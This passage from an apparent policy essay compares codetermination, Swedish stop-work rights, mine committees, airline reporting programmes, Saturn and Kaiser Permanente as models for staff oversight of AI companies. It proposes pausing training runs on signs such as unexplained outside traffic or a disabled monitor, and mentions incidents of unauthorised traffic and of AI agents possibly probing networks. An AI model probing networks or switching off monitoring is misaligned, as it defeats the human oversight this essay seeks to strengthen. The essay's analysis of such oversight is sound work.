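She thinks whistleblower protection is too weak for the job because companies can offset it with generous exit packages and confidentiality agreements. She also contrasts AI with cars, where regulators can make rules for a known object with a known use. Volkswagen, however, deceived regulators for years even though the rules on car emissions were clear. That supports her view that insiders know things regulators don't, but it weakens her hope that employees' representatives will act on that knowledge.

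Her proposal would also make a popular chief executive hard to remove, since both chambers would have a say over top management. She doesn't explain what happens if the chambers disagree. At OpenAI in November 2023, an employees' chamber would almost certainly have tried to block Sam Altman's dismissal, and it would have had a legal right to do so, whereas the staff relied on threatening to leave.

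The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests several milder changes. Committees run by employees, including support staff and quality testers as well as elite engineers, could take over some of management's decisions. A rotating council of experts and members of the public could hold a seat on the board. The essay also praises a biotechnology company that gave its staff shares with extra votes. The essay acknowledges that employees may lack the information they need and may not act in the public interest when a few of them stand to make a lot of money.

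### Colleagues, company or public

Suppose employees elect a safety researcher to the board, and she thinks a new model has a 2% chance of causing a serious attack on outsiders. Most of her colleagues want to release it because a delay would lower the value of their shares. If her job is to represent them, she should vote for the release.

Under company law, directors in Germany, Britain and America owe their duty to the company, whoever chose them. A researcher who holds an employee seat on the board should therefore ask whether releasing a model is good for the company. Lawsuits and lost customers count against a release, but harm that nobody can trace to the model may not. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that employees in common-law countries have very little ability to enforce directors' duty to the company.

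OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so a director elected by employees at either company could lawfully vote against a release for the public's sake. The employees could then vote that director out at the next election.

Under German law, an employee director's colleagues need a three-quarters majority to remove her before her term ends, and the company may not penalise her for her work on the board. But she loses her seat if she stops being an employee. An American company that copied the system without limiting its right to dismiss staff could therefore remove a director by firing her.

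Safety staff might not win a seat, because they are a small minority. Freeman and Lazear suggest choosing council members by lot, as courts choose juries, to give minorities their fair share. If safety staff were 5% of the workforce, a council of ten chosen this way would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. A reserved seat would be more reliable, and the 1976 act already reserves one for executive staff.

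Even a safety researcher in a reserved seat would represent a group of employees. She would be useful to the public mainly because she understands the tests and could tell the other directors when executives describe them misleadingly. The old coal and steel boards suggest a way to represent outsiders: employees and shareholders could have equal numbers, with a neutral director holding the deciding vote. A regulator or an independent trust could choose that director for her concern for the public. Such a board would sometimes approve releases that its safety staff opposed, but the executives would have to persuade someone who didn't stand to profit.

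### How Germany got codetermination, and how companies avoid it

German employees won their strongest rights when company owners were weak. After the Second World War, Britain occupied the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel. Many industrialists had served the Nazi war economy and feared losing their companies. German History in Documents and Images' *Co-determination Law* (1951) describes how union leaders proposed giving employees as many supervisory board seats as shareholders, and the British liked the idea and introduced it in 1947.

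When unions feared that the new West German government would take those rights away, steelworkers and miners voted overwhelmingly to strike. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer negotiated a compromise with the union leader Hans Böckler. The compromise preserved equal representation in coal and steel but did not extend it to other industries, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Works Constitution Act* (1952). This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument well, since workers used a temporary advantage to get a law.

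The 1976 act was weaker because it was a compromise. The Social Democrats wanted equality, but they governed with the more business-friendly Free Democrats, who secured the shareholders' casting vote and the seat for executive staff. Employers still challenged the act, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in 1979, partly because the shareholders kept the final say.

These laws have outlasted many chief executives and changes of government, and they still protect steelworkers, whose skills are much less scarce than they were in 1951. Few other forms of employee voice have survived such changes. But the strong coal and steel model now covers few companies because those industries have shrunk, and unions never won it for the industries that replaced them.

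Companies have also found ways around the laws:

- A company can become a *Societas Europaea*, a European form of company, before it reaches 500 or 2,000 employees. It can then usually keep its existing level of employee representation however much it grows.
- It can use a foreign legal form, or put a foundation at the top of the group, because the 1976 act lists the legal forms it covers.
- It can ignore the law and wait for somebody to take it to court.

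Around 2020, the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the unions, counted more than 300 large companies that avoided equal representation in such ways. A fast-growing AI company could easily choose the European form while it was still small. Its employees would have to ask for board seats before the conversion, when they might see little need for them.

### What British and American law would allow

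DeepMind's staff already have a right to something like a weak works council. Under 2004 British regulations, a request from 2% of an employer's staff, and at least 15 people, can oblige the employer to negotiate a procedure for informing and consulting them. If the talks fail, default rules require the employer to inform elected representatives about the business and consult them on major changes to work. The representatives could not veto anything, and the maximum penalty for ignoring them is £75,000. Staff could still make this request even if the unions lost a recognition ballot.

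In America, the *Electromation* rule makes it legally risky for management to set up a council to discuss working conditions. Volkswagen ran into this problem at its Tennessee factory, where it was open to a German-style works council but needed an independent union first. In 2014 the workers rejected the union by 712 votes to 626.

Board seats are legally simpler. No federal law requires them. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill in 2018 that would have let employees elect 40% of directors at very large companies, but it never passed. A company can still create employee seats voluntarily. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders elect directors, so a company could issue a special class of shares to an employee-controlled trust and let that class elect one or more directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already elects directors in a similar way.

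Whether an employee board seat lasted would depend on the details of the company's charter. Chrysler put the president of the car workers' union on its board in 1980, when it needed concessions from the union to survive, and his successor later took over the seat. The company dropped the seat in 1991, long after the crisis. Under Delaware law, a special class of shareholders must approve any charter amendment that harms its rights, so if employees elected their director as such a class, an AI company couldn't remove the seat as easily as Chrysler did. It might still remove the seat by merging with another company, unless the charter also required the class to approve mergers.

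## Elected safety representatives and joint reporting in dangerous industries

An AI training run can go wrong in an afternoon, too quickly for a supervisory board that may meet only a few times a year to respond. Mining, aviation and offshore oil have faced the same problem for much longer, and they give some powers to employees who work close to the danger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to do so. It argues that before disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people inside the organisation knew about the hazard, but social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on it. Hindsight makes this argument look a little stronger than it is, because investigators rarely look for warnings that turned out to be wrong. Anyone who gives employees the power to stop work has to plan for mistaken warnings too.

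### The Swedish right to stop work

Every Swedish workplace with at least five employees must have a safety representative, and the employer has no part in choosing them. Under *The Swedish Work Environment Act*, the union that has a collective agreement with the employer appoints the representative. If there is no such union, the employees choose one themselves.

Suppose a representative in a warehouse sees colleagues working under a rack that has begun to buckle. She first asks the employer to fix it immediately. If that fails, and the danger to life or health is serious and immediate, she can order the work to stop. She tells the employer which legal power she is using and writes down what she reported and why.

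If the employer agrees with the safety representative, it fixes the rack, and work resumes when she accepts that it is safe. If the employer disagrees, it has to call the government inspectorate, the Swedish Work Environment Authority. According to the authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, an inspector normally visits the same or the following day, though the authority sometimes decides by telephone. The authority either prohibits the work or lets the employer restart immediately. Either side then has three weeks to appeal to a court.

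When a Swedish safety representative stops work, it stays stopped until the authority rules. Delay therefore hurts the employer, whereas under most arrangements at AI companies it hurts the objector, because work continues while somebody considers the objection. The Swedish representative owes nothing for lost production, even if the inspector decides she was wrong. The employer must give her the documents she needs and may not worsen her pay or conditions because of her role.

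In 2025, employers referred 112 stops to the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket), up from 76 the year before, according to its annual report. Inspectors made 51 visits. In many of the other cases the authority got the two sides to settle, and in some it based its decision on documents and phone calls. Health and social care had the most stops, followed by schools. The most common reasons were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment.

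Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024) reports that unions count about 96,000 safety representatives in Sweden. That is about one disputed stop a year for every 860 representatives. Nobody counts the stops that employers accept, but the rate is still low enough to reassure executives who expect constant interruptions. It could also mean that representatives are afraid to use their power to stop work. Union officials told the authority's researchers that fear of falling out with the boss, insecure jobs and lack of time put people off the role. Employers' groups thought most representatives had enough time. The authority's figures don't include how many stops it upheld, so they can't be used to assess the representatives' judgment.

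For less urgent hazards, a representative can ask the employer for a specific improvement or an investigation. If the employer doesn't answer promptly or doesn't deal with the request in a reasonable time, the representative can take it to the authority, which must consider issuing an order. Representatives brought 469 of these cases in 2025, about four times the number of disputed stops.

The right to stop work dates from the 1970s and does well on all three tests of durability. A new chief executive can't abolish it, it applies precisely when stopping costs money, and care assistants have it as much as engineers with scarce skills do.

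### Mine committees in the United States

*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) describes committees of miners in unionised American coal mines that carry out their own inspections, accompany federal inspectors and follow the company's appeals against penalties. In extreme cases, a contract between the United Mine Workers of America and an association of coal companies allows the committees to shut a hazardous section.

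If methane is building up in a section, for example, a committee member first raises it with management. If the committee believes the danger is imminent, it can require the company to withdraw the miners. The company must comply and can dispute the decision afterwards. Under the contract, committee members who close an area arbitrarily can lose their places.

Federal law also lets miners' representatives demand an immediate inspection, and an inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out until the company has removed it. A miner who says the company fired him for complaining can usually get his job back while the case is going on, unless his complaint is frivolous. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had no comparable protection, and a long legal case would give them little influence over a model the company releases in the meantime.

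Morantz compared union and non-union underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010. She combined federal injury records with data on mine size, coal thickness, extraction method and other characteristics to account for differences that affect accidents. Unionisation was associated with 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths (95% confidence intervals). The difference was larger at big mines.

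Union mines reported more injuries in total. Morantz thinks this is because their miners report minor injuries more freely, whereas deaths and severe injuries are hard to hide at any mine. An AI company that gave its staff a safe way to report problems might likewise look more dangerous than its rivals for a while. A regulator that punished companies for the number of reports would give them a reason to discourage reporting.

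Her result is the strongest evidence for these arrangements, but she could not assign unions to mines at random, so union mines may have been safer for some reason missing from her data. She also measured the effect of the whole union, including its training and its pressure on inspectors, rather than the separate effect of the power to close a section. Earlier studies of the 1970s had found no benefit, or even more injuries at union mines. Some used poor data, but labour relations were also terrible then, with 414 strikes at bituminous coal mines in 1978 alone. A committee may struggle to improve safety when miners and managers are in conflict over other issues.

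Unions don't prevent every disaster. Thirteen miners died in explosions at a unionised Alabama mine in 2001. The contractual power to close a section also depends on a union renewing the contract. Miners at a non-union mine can still call a federal inspector, but they can't shut a section themselves.

### Whether a committee needs a union

Companies that dislike unions often set up their own safety committees, but British evidence suggests that it matters who picks the members. The economists Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl used a 1990 workplace survey to compare injuries at manufacturing plants. Plants where management handled safety alone had about 11 injuries per 1,000 employees. Plants with a safety committee where unions appointed all the employee members had 5.7 fewer per 1,000, a reduction of roughly half.

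I would not rely too heavily on the exact figure, because it comes from one survey in one year, and better-run companies may have been more willing to accept such committees. Morantz notes that most studies across industries find no statistically significant reduction in accidents from unions. Differences in reporting may partly explain this, for the reason she found in coal.

In 1991, Oregon required safety committees in union and non-union workplaces alike. The economist David Weil found that the gap between the two in the enforcement of safety law then grew, although some people had hoped that committees would do for non-union workers what unions did for their members. Union members used their committees to get more out of inspectors, while employees without a union to train and defend them made less use of theirs. Weil measured enforcement, not injuries. Nearly all research staff at AI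 companies also lack a union, so a law requiring each company to have a safety committee might produce committees that meet regularly but never challenge management.

### How airlines, unions and the regulator share reports

The Aviation Safety Action Program exists to make pilots willing to report their own mistakes. Suppose an airline captain mishears an instruction, descends to the wrong altitude, then notices and climbs back, perhaps without anyone else knowing. She may lose her licence if she reports it, but if she doesn't, another crew may make the same mistake and hit something.

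The captain sends her report to a manager at the airline, who passes it to a committee of three people, one each from management, the pilots' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee first decides whether to accept the report. The programme's protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate falsification. If the committee accepts the report, it investigates and chooses a remedy, such as retraining, which stays out of her personnel file. The FAA takes no action against her unless she fails to complete the remedy.

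The committee works by consensus, meaning each member can live with the decision, even if it is nobody's first choice. If the three members can't agree on a report about a possible violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it. The union therefore helps decide how the programme treats a pilot, but it has no veto.

The committee has less power over the airline. It may find that the captain's mistake came from a badly written checklist and recommend a new one, but the company can adopt the recommendation, change it or turn it down. The programme's manager records the reason for any refusal and should raise such problems with company and FAA management. This is consultation, although the regulator's participation makes it harder to ignore than most.

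The FAA issued its first guidance in January 1997, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, and an early trial covered only the pilots of one airline. By 2009 there were 172 agreements, including some for mechanics, dispatchers and flight attendants. The FAA says it could not otherwise obtain much of the information, which is plausible for mistakes that only the crew noticed. It is much harder to estimate how many accidents the programme has prevented, because fatal crashes are rare and airlines were adopting other safety measures at the same time.

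### The programmes that lapsed

Any of the parties can leave an agreement, and in the late 2000s several did. The pilots' programme at American Airlines ended in October 2008 because the company and the union could not agree on terms for renewing it, mainly over how far it should protect pilots from discipline by the airline itself. Pilots' programmes at Delta, Comair and US Airways had also stopped during labour disputes. Each side could withhold the programme from the other, so it became part of these disputes even though nobody involved had decided that safety reports were useless.

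The airlines and unions later restored these programmes. By ending them, pilots had lost their protection and airlines their best source of information about mistakes. Government pressure probably also helped. After a commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, the head of the FAA publicly asked airlines and unions to commit to reporting programmes.

By the durability standard used here, the programme failed when conflict became costly and then recovered. A similar programme at an AI company would be more fragile because no American regulator could press the two sides to revive it. Congress strengthened the airline programme in 2018 by creating a presumption that a report qualifies unless the committee finds otherwise, but this presumption helps only where an agreement exists. Sweden's stop-work right can't lapse this way because it doesn't depend on an agreement.

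### Piper Alpha

British unions have appointed safety representatives on land since 1978, but the rules did not at first cover offshore oil platforms, where unions were weak. On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, and 167 men died. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed one of its safety valves. The neighbouring Claymore platform kept sending oil into a shared pipeline for about an hour after the first explosion.

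Regulations that took effect in September 1989 let offshore workers elect safety representatives whether or not they belonged to a union. Representatives can inspect the platform, investigate accidents and contact government inspectors, but they can't order work to stop. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought that union backing could help representatives resist pressure, but he did not recommend that unions appoint them. Parliament banned retaliation against representatives in 1992. The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

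Between 2004 and 2007, more than fifteen years after safety representatives began inspecting offshore installations, inspectors visited nearly 100 installations and still found serious failings in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. In 2011 a committee of MPs heard conflicting evidence about whether companies intimidated representatives, and asked the government to discuss with industry and unions how to prevent intimidation.

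The representatives may have achieved something, but nobody can separate their effect from that of other changes, because Britain rewrote nearly all its offshore safety law in those years. Still, their right to inspect equipment and complain about it was evidently not enough to get it repaired.

### What representatives need in order to work

| | Sweden | US union coal mines | US airline programme | British offshore platforms |
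|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the representatives | The union, or employees if there is none | The union | The union or employee group | The workforce, by election |
| Can they stop work? | Yes | Yes, by contract | No | No |
| Who settles a dispute | A government inspector | An inspector or an arbitrator | The FAA on possible violations, the airline on wider changes | The platform's manager, unless an inspector steps in |
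| Protection for those who speak up | No liability for losses and no worse treatment at work | Possible return to work while a case continues | No FAA penalty on accepted reports | A legal ban on retaliation |

Workers need to choose their representatives without the employer's help, but this is not enough, since offshore workers had elections and still reported intimidation. Protection against retaliation has to work quickly, and the case of Boeing's authorised employees showed that it also has to cover pay and promotion.

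Safety representatives need time to build expertise. Sweden kept a national register of them until 2008, and 40% to 45% of the names changed each year, although the normal term is three years. A warehouse representative can learn the basics in a few months, but someone who has to judge whether an AI agent is probing a network or running a clumsy test would need much longer, and would have to keep learning as the models changed.

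The inspector probably matters most. A representative who can call one only has to keep people safe until the inspector arrives, without having to persuade her manager. An inspector also makes it easier for an employer to accept the right to stop work, because a mistaken stop lasts only a day.

### When the danger is to outsiders

Miners who close a section are protecting their own lives. The Swedish stop-work right likewise covers only danger to employees and hired workers. If AI agents in a Stockholm data centre began attacking a hospital's computers, the safety representative could not use the right to stop them, since nobody at the company would be in danger. American law has the same limit. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that lets employees refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. The case concerned two men who refused to walk on a wire screen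 over a factory floor because a colleague had recently fallen through it to his death. An AI tester working at a desk does not face that kind of danger, so the rule would not cover her if she refused a task because it put the public at risk.

Protecting workers can conflict with protecting the public. If a safety representative stops work at a care home because a resident is violent, the other residents may have to wait for help.

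Airlines are a closer comparison. Pilots have an obvious reason to report mistakes because they share their passengers' danger, but mechanics and dispatchers, who stay on the ground, report theirs too. Another incentive is that the reporting programme protects them from a regulator who could end their careers. AI researchers have no licence to lose, so an equivalent programme would have to protect them from their employer, which is the issue American Airlines and its pilots fell out over.

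### A stop-work right for a training run

An AI company, or a law, could adapt the Swedish procedure to a training run like this:

1. Safety and monitoring staff elect representatives, with enough of them for one to be on call at any hour. They can see the live monitoring.
2. A representative may order a pause if she sees a serious and immediate danger to anyone, inside or outside the company. Some events are enough by themselves, such as unexplained traffic to an outside network or a monitoring system that someone has switched off.
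3. Engineers save the state of the model, so that the run can continue later from the same point, and cut the agents' access to tools and networks.
4. The company either fixes the fault to the representative's satisfaction or calls an inspector.
5. The inspector reads the logs, questions both sides and rules within a day. The run stays paused until then.

The second step might have helped at OpenAI in May 2026, when engineers noticed unauthorised traffic but did not understand what it meant. A representative could have paused the tests until someone explained it. The drawback is more false alarms, because most strange traffic presumably has an ordinary explanation.

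How many false alarms a company can afford depends on the inspector's speed. Let *c* be the cost of a day's pause, *d* the number of days it lasts, *H* the harm that a justified pause prevents and *q* the share of pauses that are justified. Pauses are worthwhile on average if

*qH* > *cd*

Suppose that idle hardware and lost time cost $5 million a day and a justified pause prevents $100 million of harm. If an inspector rules within a day, pauses are worthwhile as long as more than 5% of them are justified. If the ruling takes two weeks, more than 70% must be justified. A representative who is right one time in ten would therefore be valuable with one-day rulings but very costly with two-week rulings. If a justified pause prevents $1 billion of harm, the threshold for a two-week pause falls to 7%, but much of that harm would fall on outsiders, and the company would be tempted to ignore it.

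No American agency has inspectors who could take this call, so somebody else has to end the pause. If the chief executive decides, the representative can again only advise, though she has gained a few hours. If she decides herself, one employee can hold up the company indefinitely, and it will respond by narrowing the list of dangers or ensuring that someone agreeable stands for election. A court would take too long. An outside evaluator under contract might be quick and competent, but the company could decline to renew the contract after an unwelcome ruling.

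An incompetent inspector could be worse than none, because wrongly ruling that a run is safe would discredit the representative who raised the concern. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Overconfidence in its design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators led people to dismiss repeated incidents. An inspector who can't read the logs without the company's help will tend to accept the company's account of them.

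A stop-work right also doesn't address dangers that develop slowly. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had warned about designs that would make future models harder to monitor, but work on such designs doesn't create an emergency on any particular day. The other Swedish procedure suits this kind of danger better. A representative could ask the company to keep its models' reasoning readable, and if it refused or stalled, a public authority would have to consider an order. The European Union could add this right fairly easily, because its AI Office can already require companies to reduce serious risks from the most powerful models. The office would then need staff who understand model design well enough to judge whether a company's refusal is reasonable.

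## Co-management by voluntary agreement at Saturn and Kaiser Permanente

American AI companies face no law like Sweden's or the German law requiring codetermination, so their employees could share power only if the company agreed. Two large American employers have voluntarily made such agreements with unions. General Motors (GM) let the United Auto Workers (UAW) help run Saturn, its small-car company, from 1985, but little of that arrangement remained by the end of 1999. The health-care group Kaiser Permanente has shared some of its management with unions since 1997. Its partnership still exists, but a long dispute over pay in 2025 and 2026 badly damaged it.

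### How Saturn shared management

In the early 1980s GM told the UAW that it could not build small cars competitively with union labour in the United States and would have to get them from cheaper countries. Don Ephlin, who ran the union's GM division, asked for a chance to try building them at home. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Rise and Fall of Saturn* describes how GM and the union sent 99 engineers, accountants, assembly workers and other specialists to study the best factories in the world, and how the group came back with a plan for a new company.

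Saturn's 1985 labour agreement was only 28 pages long. *Saturn, The GM/UAW Partnership*, by Rubinstein and Kochan, lists its main terms: everyone would work in self-directed teams, decisions would need consensus, the union would be a full partner in all business decisions, and joint committees would govern the company at every level. The union took part in business strategy, product development, manufacturing policy and the choice of suppliers and dealers.

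Saturn's most unusual feature, which local leaders added after the original agreement, was that a union member and a non-union manager ran each production department together. The company and the union jointly chose the union member in each pair. More than 400 union members eventually held full-time management jobs, and they met twice a month to discuss the business from the union's point of view.

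Rubinstein and Kochan studied whether contacts between union managers in different departments improved quality. For example, if door panels reached the assembly line slightly bent, the union manager there could phone her counterpart in the body plant, whom she knew from a union meeting, and have the machine adjusted before it bent more. The researchers surveyed about 150 department managers and compared the answers with records of how much work each department got right first time.

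Union managers averaged 4.1 regular contacts about quality in the departments that had improved most and 1.7 in the others. The number of contacts non-union managers had did not differ significantly between the two groups. Union managers' contacts statistically explained more than 60% of the variation in quality improvement. Departments also improved more when the two partners agreed on their priorities.

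This is good evidence that the union managers did real work, which some people in the industry doubted. It is weaker evidence that their phone calls caused the improvement, because the comparison covered only about 30 departments, and managers whose departments run smoothly have more time to talk. A later version of the study passed peer review and was published as Rubinstein's *The Impact of Co-Management on Quality Performance* (2000). Only Lexus and Infiniti, which cost twice as much, got higher customer ratings than Saturn.

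Rubinstein and Kochan also argued that union managers could disagree with senior executives more freely than their non-union partners could, because a union contract protected them from reprisals. They didn't test this claim, but AI safety staff would probably value this protection more than any other part of the Saturn model.

### How Saturn's partnership ended

Saturn depended on a few sponsors, and it lost them early. Ephlin had missed becoming the union's president by one vote on its executive board in 1983 and had retired by 1991, according to WardsAuto. Many in the union had distrusted the project from the start. *Labor Gives to Make Saturn Work* (Garber and Fausey, 1986) reports that GM had promised the UAW that Saturn would not set a precedent, but GM's chairman was soon talking about the need to "Saturnize" industry. Stephen Yokich, who became the union's president in 1995, told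 Kochan that he would never give Saturn another nickel. GM's support faded as well. When Kochan and Rubinstein interviewed Richard Wagoner, a later chief executive, he was surprised to hear that union members helped lead the work teams.

The decisions that hurt Saturn most were outside its control. GM cut the investment in the original business plan, and then GM and the national union argued for more than three years about whether to pay for new models. Saturn's joint committees could not approve the money themselves. Sales fell as the cars aged. Saturn had promised its workers job security, so the same workforce built fewer cars and each car cost more to build.

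Meanwhile many members had become unhappy with their union leaders. Members still ratified a new contract in 1996, by 72% to 28% (UAW, 1996). But in February 1999 they voted out every union official who had led the partnership, by about two to one. In December, 89% approved a contract that closely followed GM's standard one. It ended a scheme that had withheld 12% of pay until workers met performance targets, and gave them more elected representatives. These details come from *In Showcase of Labor-Management Teamwork, Workers Choose the Old Way* (Labor Notes, 2000), by Tom Hopp, a Saturn worker who opposed the partnership.

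In 2004 GM and the union ended what was left of the separate contract. GM later closed Saturn in the restructuring that accompanied its government bailout.

Kochan blames traditionalists at the top of GM and the UAW for Saturn's failure, while Hopp thinks the partnership was a sham that workers were right to reject. The 1999 vote supports Hopp, but in the mid-1990s Rubinstein and Kochan had found that the vast majority of members preferred Saturn to GM's usual system. Falling sales probably changed some minds, because they made it harder for the partnership to deliver bonuses and secure work.

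### The partnership at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser insures and treats its 12.9 million members and employs more than 240,000 people. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, trace its partnership with unions to a crisis in the mid-1990s, when the company faced tough competition and repeated strikes. A federal mediator brought the chief executive and union leaders together in late 1995, and the partnership began in 1997. The unions gained a larger role in decisions and in return helped sell Kaiser's health plans to union benefit funds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections*.

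The partnership has more than 3,500 "unit-based teams" of frontline staff, managers and often doctors, each of which meets regularly to improve the work of a single department, such as a hospital ward. If a team can't solve a problem, its sponsors pass it up to senior managers and union leaders. Regional councils review the partnership's work in their areas, and a joint executive committee oversees it nationally. The 2005 contract also set up a senior committee on marketing, product development and strategy, as Kochan, Eaton and colleagues describe in *Healing Together* (2009).

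Job security was one of the unions' first big gains. Under a 1999 agreement that is still in force, Kaiser must try to retrain or transfer employees whose jobs it eliminates, and must keep them on the payroll for a year if it can't find them other work. This helped when Kaiser replaced paper medical records with electronic ones, because staff could cooperate without fearing immediate dismissal.

Kaiser also pays for much of the unions' partnership work through a joint trust. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), an offer to three unions, puts the contribution for the Alliance of Health Care Unions at $11 million a year, up from $8 million. The Alliance represents about 62,000 employees, so the contribution is about $180 per employee.

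The partnership seems to have produced results. MIT OpenCourseWare credits it with helping to turn around Kaiser's finances in its first decade, and credits high-performing teams with better care, fewer workplace injuries and better attendance. This evidence needs some caution, partly because the partnership's own trust paid for *The Kaiser Permanente Labor Management Partnership*, the evaluation by Kochan, McKersie and colleagues (2005). It is also hard to tell whether high-performing teams improve their departments or are more likely to form in well-run ones.

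### From the split to the strikes of 2026

In 2017 the partnership covered more than 116,000 employees in 28 local unions, according to the Labor Management Partnership, the joint body that runs it. The next year the unions split into the Alliance and the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, which now negotiate separately. The Coalition's contract lasts until September 2027.

The Alliance's talks with Kaiser in 2021 were hostile. Kaiser wanted to pay new employees less than existing ones, and dropped the idea only shortly before a planned strike. Leaders on both sides hoped the negotiations that opened in May 2025 would go better, and the talks on AI did. Seventeen representatives from each side spent more than 150 hours on the subject and reached an agreement in August. It creates a national task force of five union and five management members, who can discuss planned AI systems and make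 recommendations but cannot block anything. The agreement also calls for the unit-based teams to suggest uses for AI.

The negotiators argued most about when employees should become involved. The unions wanted to help define the problem a new system was meant to solve. Some managers thought employees could realistically be involved only once Kaiser was planning how to introduce the system. One manager warned that a promise to involve staff "at inception" would lead to endless complaints, because nobody could say when inception was. In the final text, the negotiators agreed only that employees' input "may include" identifying problems.

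The talks on pay broke down. The Alliance's national contract expired on 30 September 2025, and its unions held a five-day strike in October. Kaiser offered a rise of 21.5% over four years. On 15 December it stopped national bargaining. In *The Alliance will not be divided! It's time for a fair contract!*, the Alliance of Health Care Unions calls this a refusal to bargain in good faith. Fierce Healthcare's *Massive Kaiser Permanente strike ends, though contracts are still being finalized* reports that Kaiser accused a union negotiator of using supposed evidence of misconduct as leverage in the negotiations. The union disputed this and said Kaiser was using the matter to avoid negotiating.

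In January Kaiser moved the remaining issues to separate talks with each local union. Kaiser Permanente's *Local bargaining tables are the most effective path to secure new contracts* argues that the partnership agreement never required national bargaining, and says the company will ask a court to confirm this. CBS News' *Thousands of Kaiser Permanente workers across California go on strike* reports that about 31,000 nurses and other staff in California and Hawaii began an open-ended strike on 26 January. They returned to work in late February with the 21.5% raise Kaiser had offered in October, though their union says the strike also won better staffing terms. *Alliance union agreements ratified* (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026) reports that employees had ratified 52 local contracts by 16 April.

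The partnership survived, but its future form is uncertain. Kaiser's proposal to the three unions moved pay and benefits into local contracts and put the partnership's structure and unit-based teams into a separate addendum, with a first term ending on 31 December 2026. Talks on how to "reconstitute" the partnership are due to finish the same day, unless both sides extend them. If they can't agree on a new term, the addendum lasts as long as the underlying 2018 partnership agreement.

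The new AI agreement has not settled the issue at Kaiser either. Vinasco (2026) reported in *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* that nurses planned to picket across California on 1 September. Their union, the California Nurses Association, has stayed out of the partnership.

### Answering to members and to the company

A union that helps manage a company is accountable to both its members and the company. Its members expect it to take their side against management, while the company expects it to support the decisions it made jointly with management.

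A new absence policy at Saturn caused trouble because the union had helped shape it. A worker facing discipline for missing shifts to look after a sick child might find that the manager applying the policy belonged to the union too. Rubinstein and Kochan found that members saw the union partners as managers rather than defenders. From 1995 members could elect 14 coordinators with the power to file complaints on their behalf, but in 1999 there was still only one elected representative for every 560 workers.

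Kaiser used the unions' obligations as partners against them. In January 2026 it said that much of the Alliance's activity during the dispute violated the partnership agreement, and sued the Alliance and its member unions. A union that has promised to cooperate has to consider whether a harsh leaflet or a strike could lead to a lawsuit.

An AI company's staff council could face both problems. Suppose it approves a release, and the company later fires a tester for telling an outside evaluator that the model wasn't ready. The council would have to defend someone who had criticised its decision. It would be better to elect two groups, one to share decisions with management and another to defend individual employees. The members who share decisions would also need protection by contract, since they might count as managers under *Yeshiva*.

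### How the two cases do on the tests of durability

| Test | Saturn | Kaiser Permanente |
|---|---|---|
| Change of leadership | Failed once its sponsors had gone | Passed, with several chief executives since 1997 |
| Costly conflict | Failed when GM held back money for new models | Partly passed, since national bargaining ended but the teams and job security remained |
| Loss of scarcity | No clear test, because the workers' skills were not especially scarce | Passed for job security during the move to electronic records |

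Kaiser's job-security terms may have lasted because they are in a separate agreement, which stayed in force when the national contract expired. The March 2026 proposal states that the terms continue.

Two cases cannot prove that this was the reason, or show whether voluntary partnerships usually last. Saturn might have closed under an ordinary contract too, since any car company struggles without new models. Researchers also chose Saturn and Kaiser because their partnerships were unusually ambitious. Kochan, who studied both, advised Kaiser and the Alliance on AI before he observed their talks. Both partnerships began with established unions, which AI companies don't have. The research measured quality and working life, not whether employees would stop a product that endangered outsiders.

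### What an AI company's staff council would need

A council needs a say where the important decisions are made. Saturn's union helped choose suppliers, but GM decided whether Saturn would get a new car. Similarly, a council at Google DeepMind could share every decision made in the London office and still have no influence on a Pentagon contract that Google signs in California. It would need a seat where Google approves such contracts, divides computing power and sets release dates. Kaiser's AI talks had a similar weakness, because few of the managers present chose the technology that Kaiser buys.

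The council also needs more than one sponsor, so that a new chief executive can't abolish it alone. The agreement could require the board, the staff and an outside body to consent before the council is abolished. At Anthropic, the outside body could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But consent rules won't protect a council from its own electorate if they dislike it, as happened at Saturn when members voted out the partnership's leaders.

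Kaiser's proposal lets the unions spend the trust's money only on partnership work, and ends the payments for any of the three unions that leaves the Alliance. A council funded this way could train its members but probably could not pay a lawyer to challenge the company. An AI company could instead give several years' funding in advance to an independent trustee. Ten analysts at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about as much as one standout researcher. If the council dealt with working conditions, *Electromation* would limit how much the company could support it.

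Finally, somebody has to settle deadlocks. Saturn relied on consensus, and Kaiser passes disagreements up to senior leaders, which doesn't work when those leaders disagree with each other. Kaiser's national contract allowed arbitration of some disputes, but the March proposal excluded national disputes filed after the contract had expired, when relations were at their worst. An AI company could name an arbitrator in advance, give her three days to decide whether the testers had finished their planned tests, and hold the release until she ruled. The agreement should also keep this procedure in force after it expires, until both sides have signed a new one.

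## Employee shareholdings and vetoes over owners

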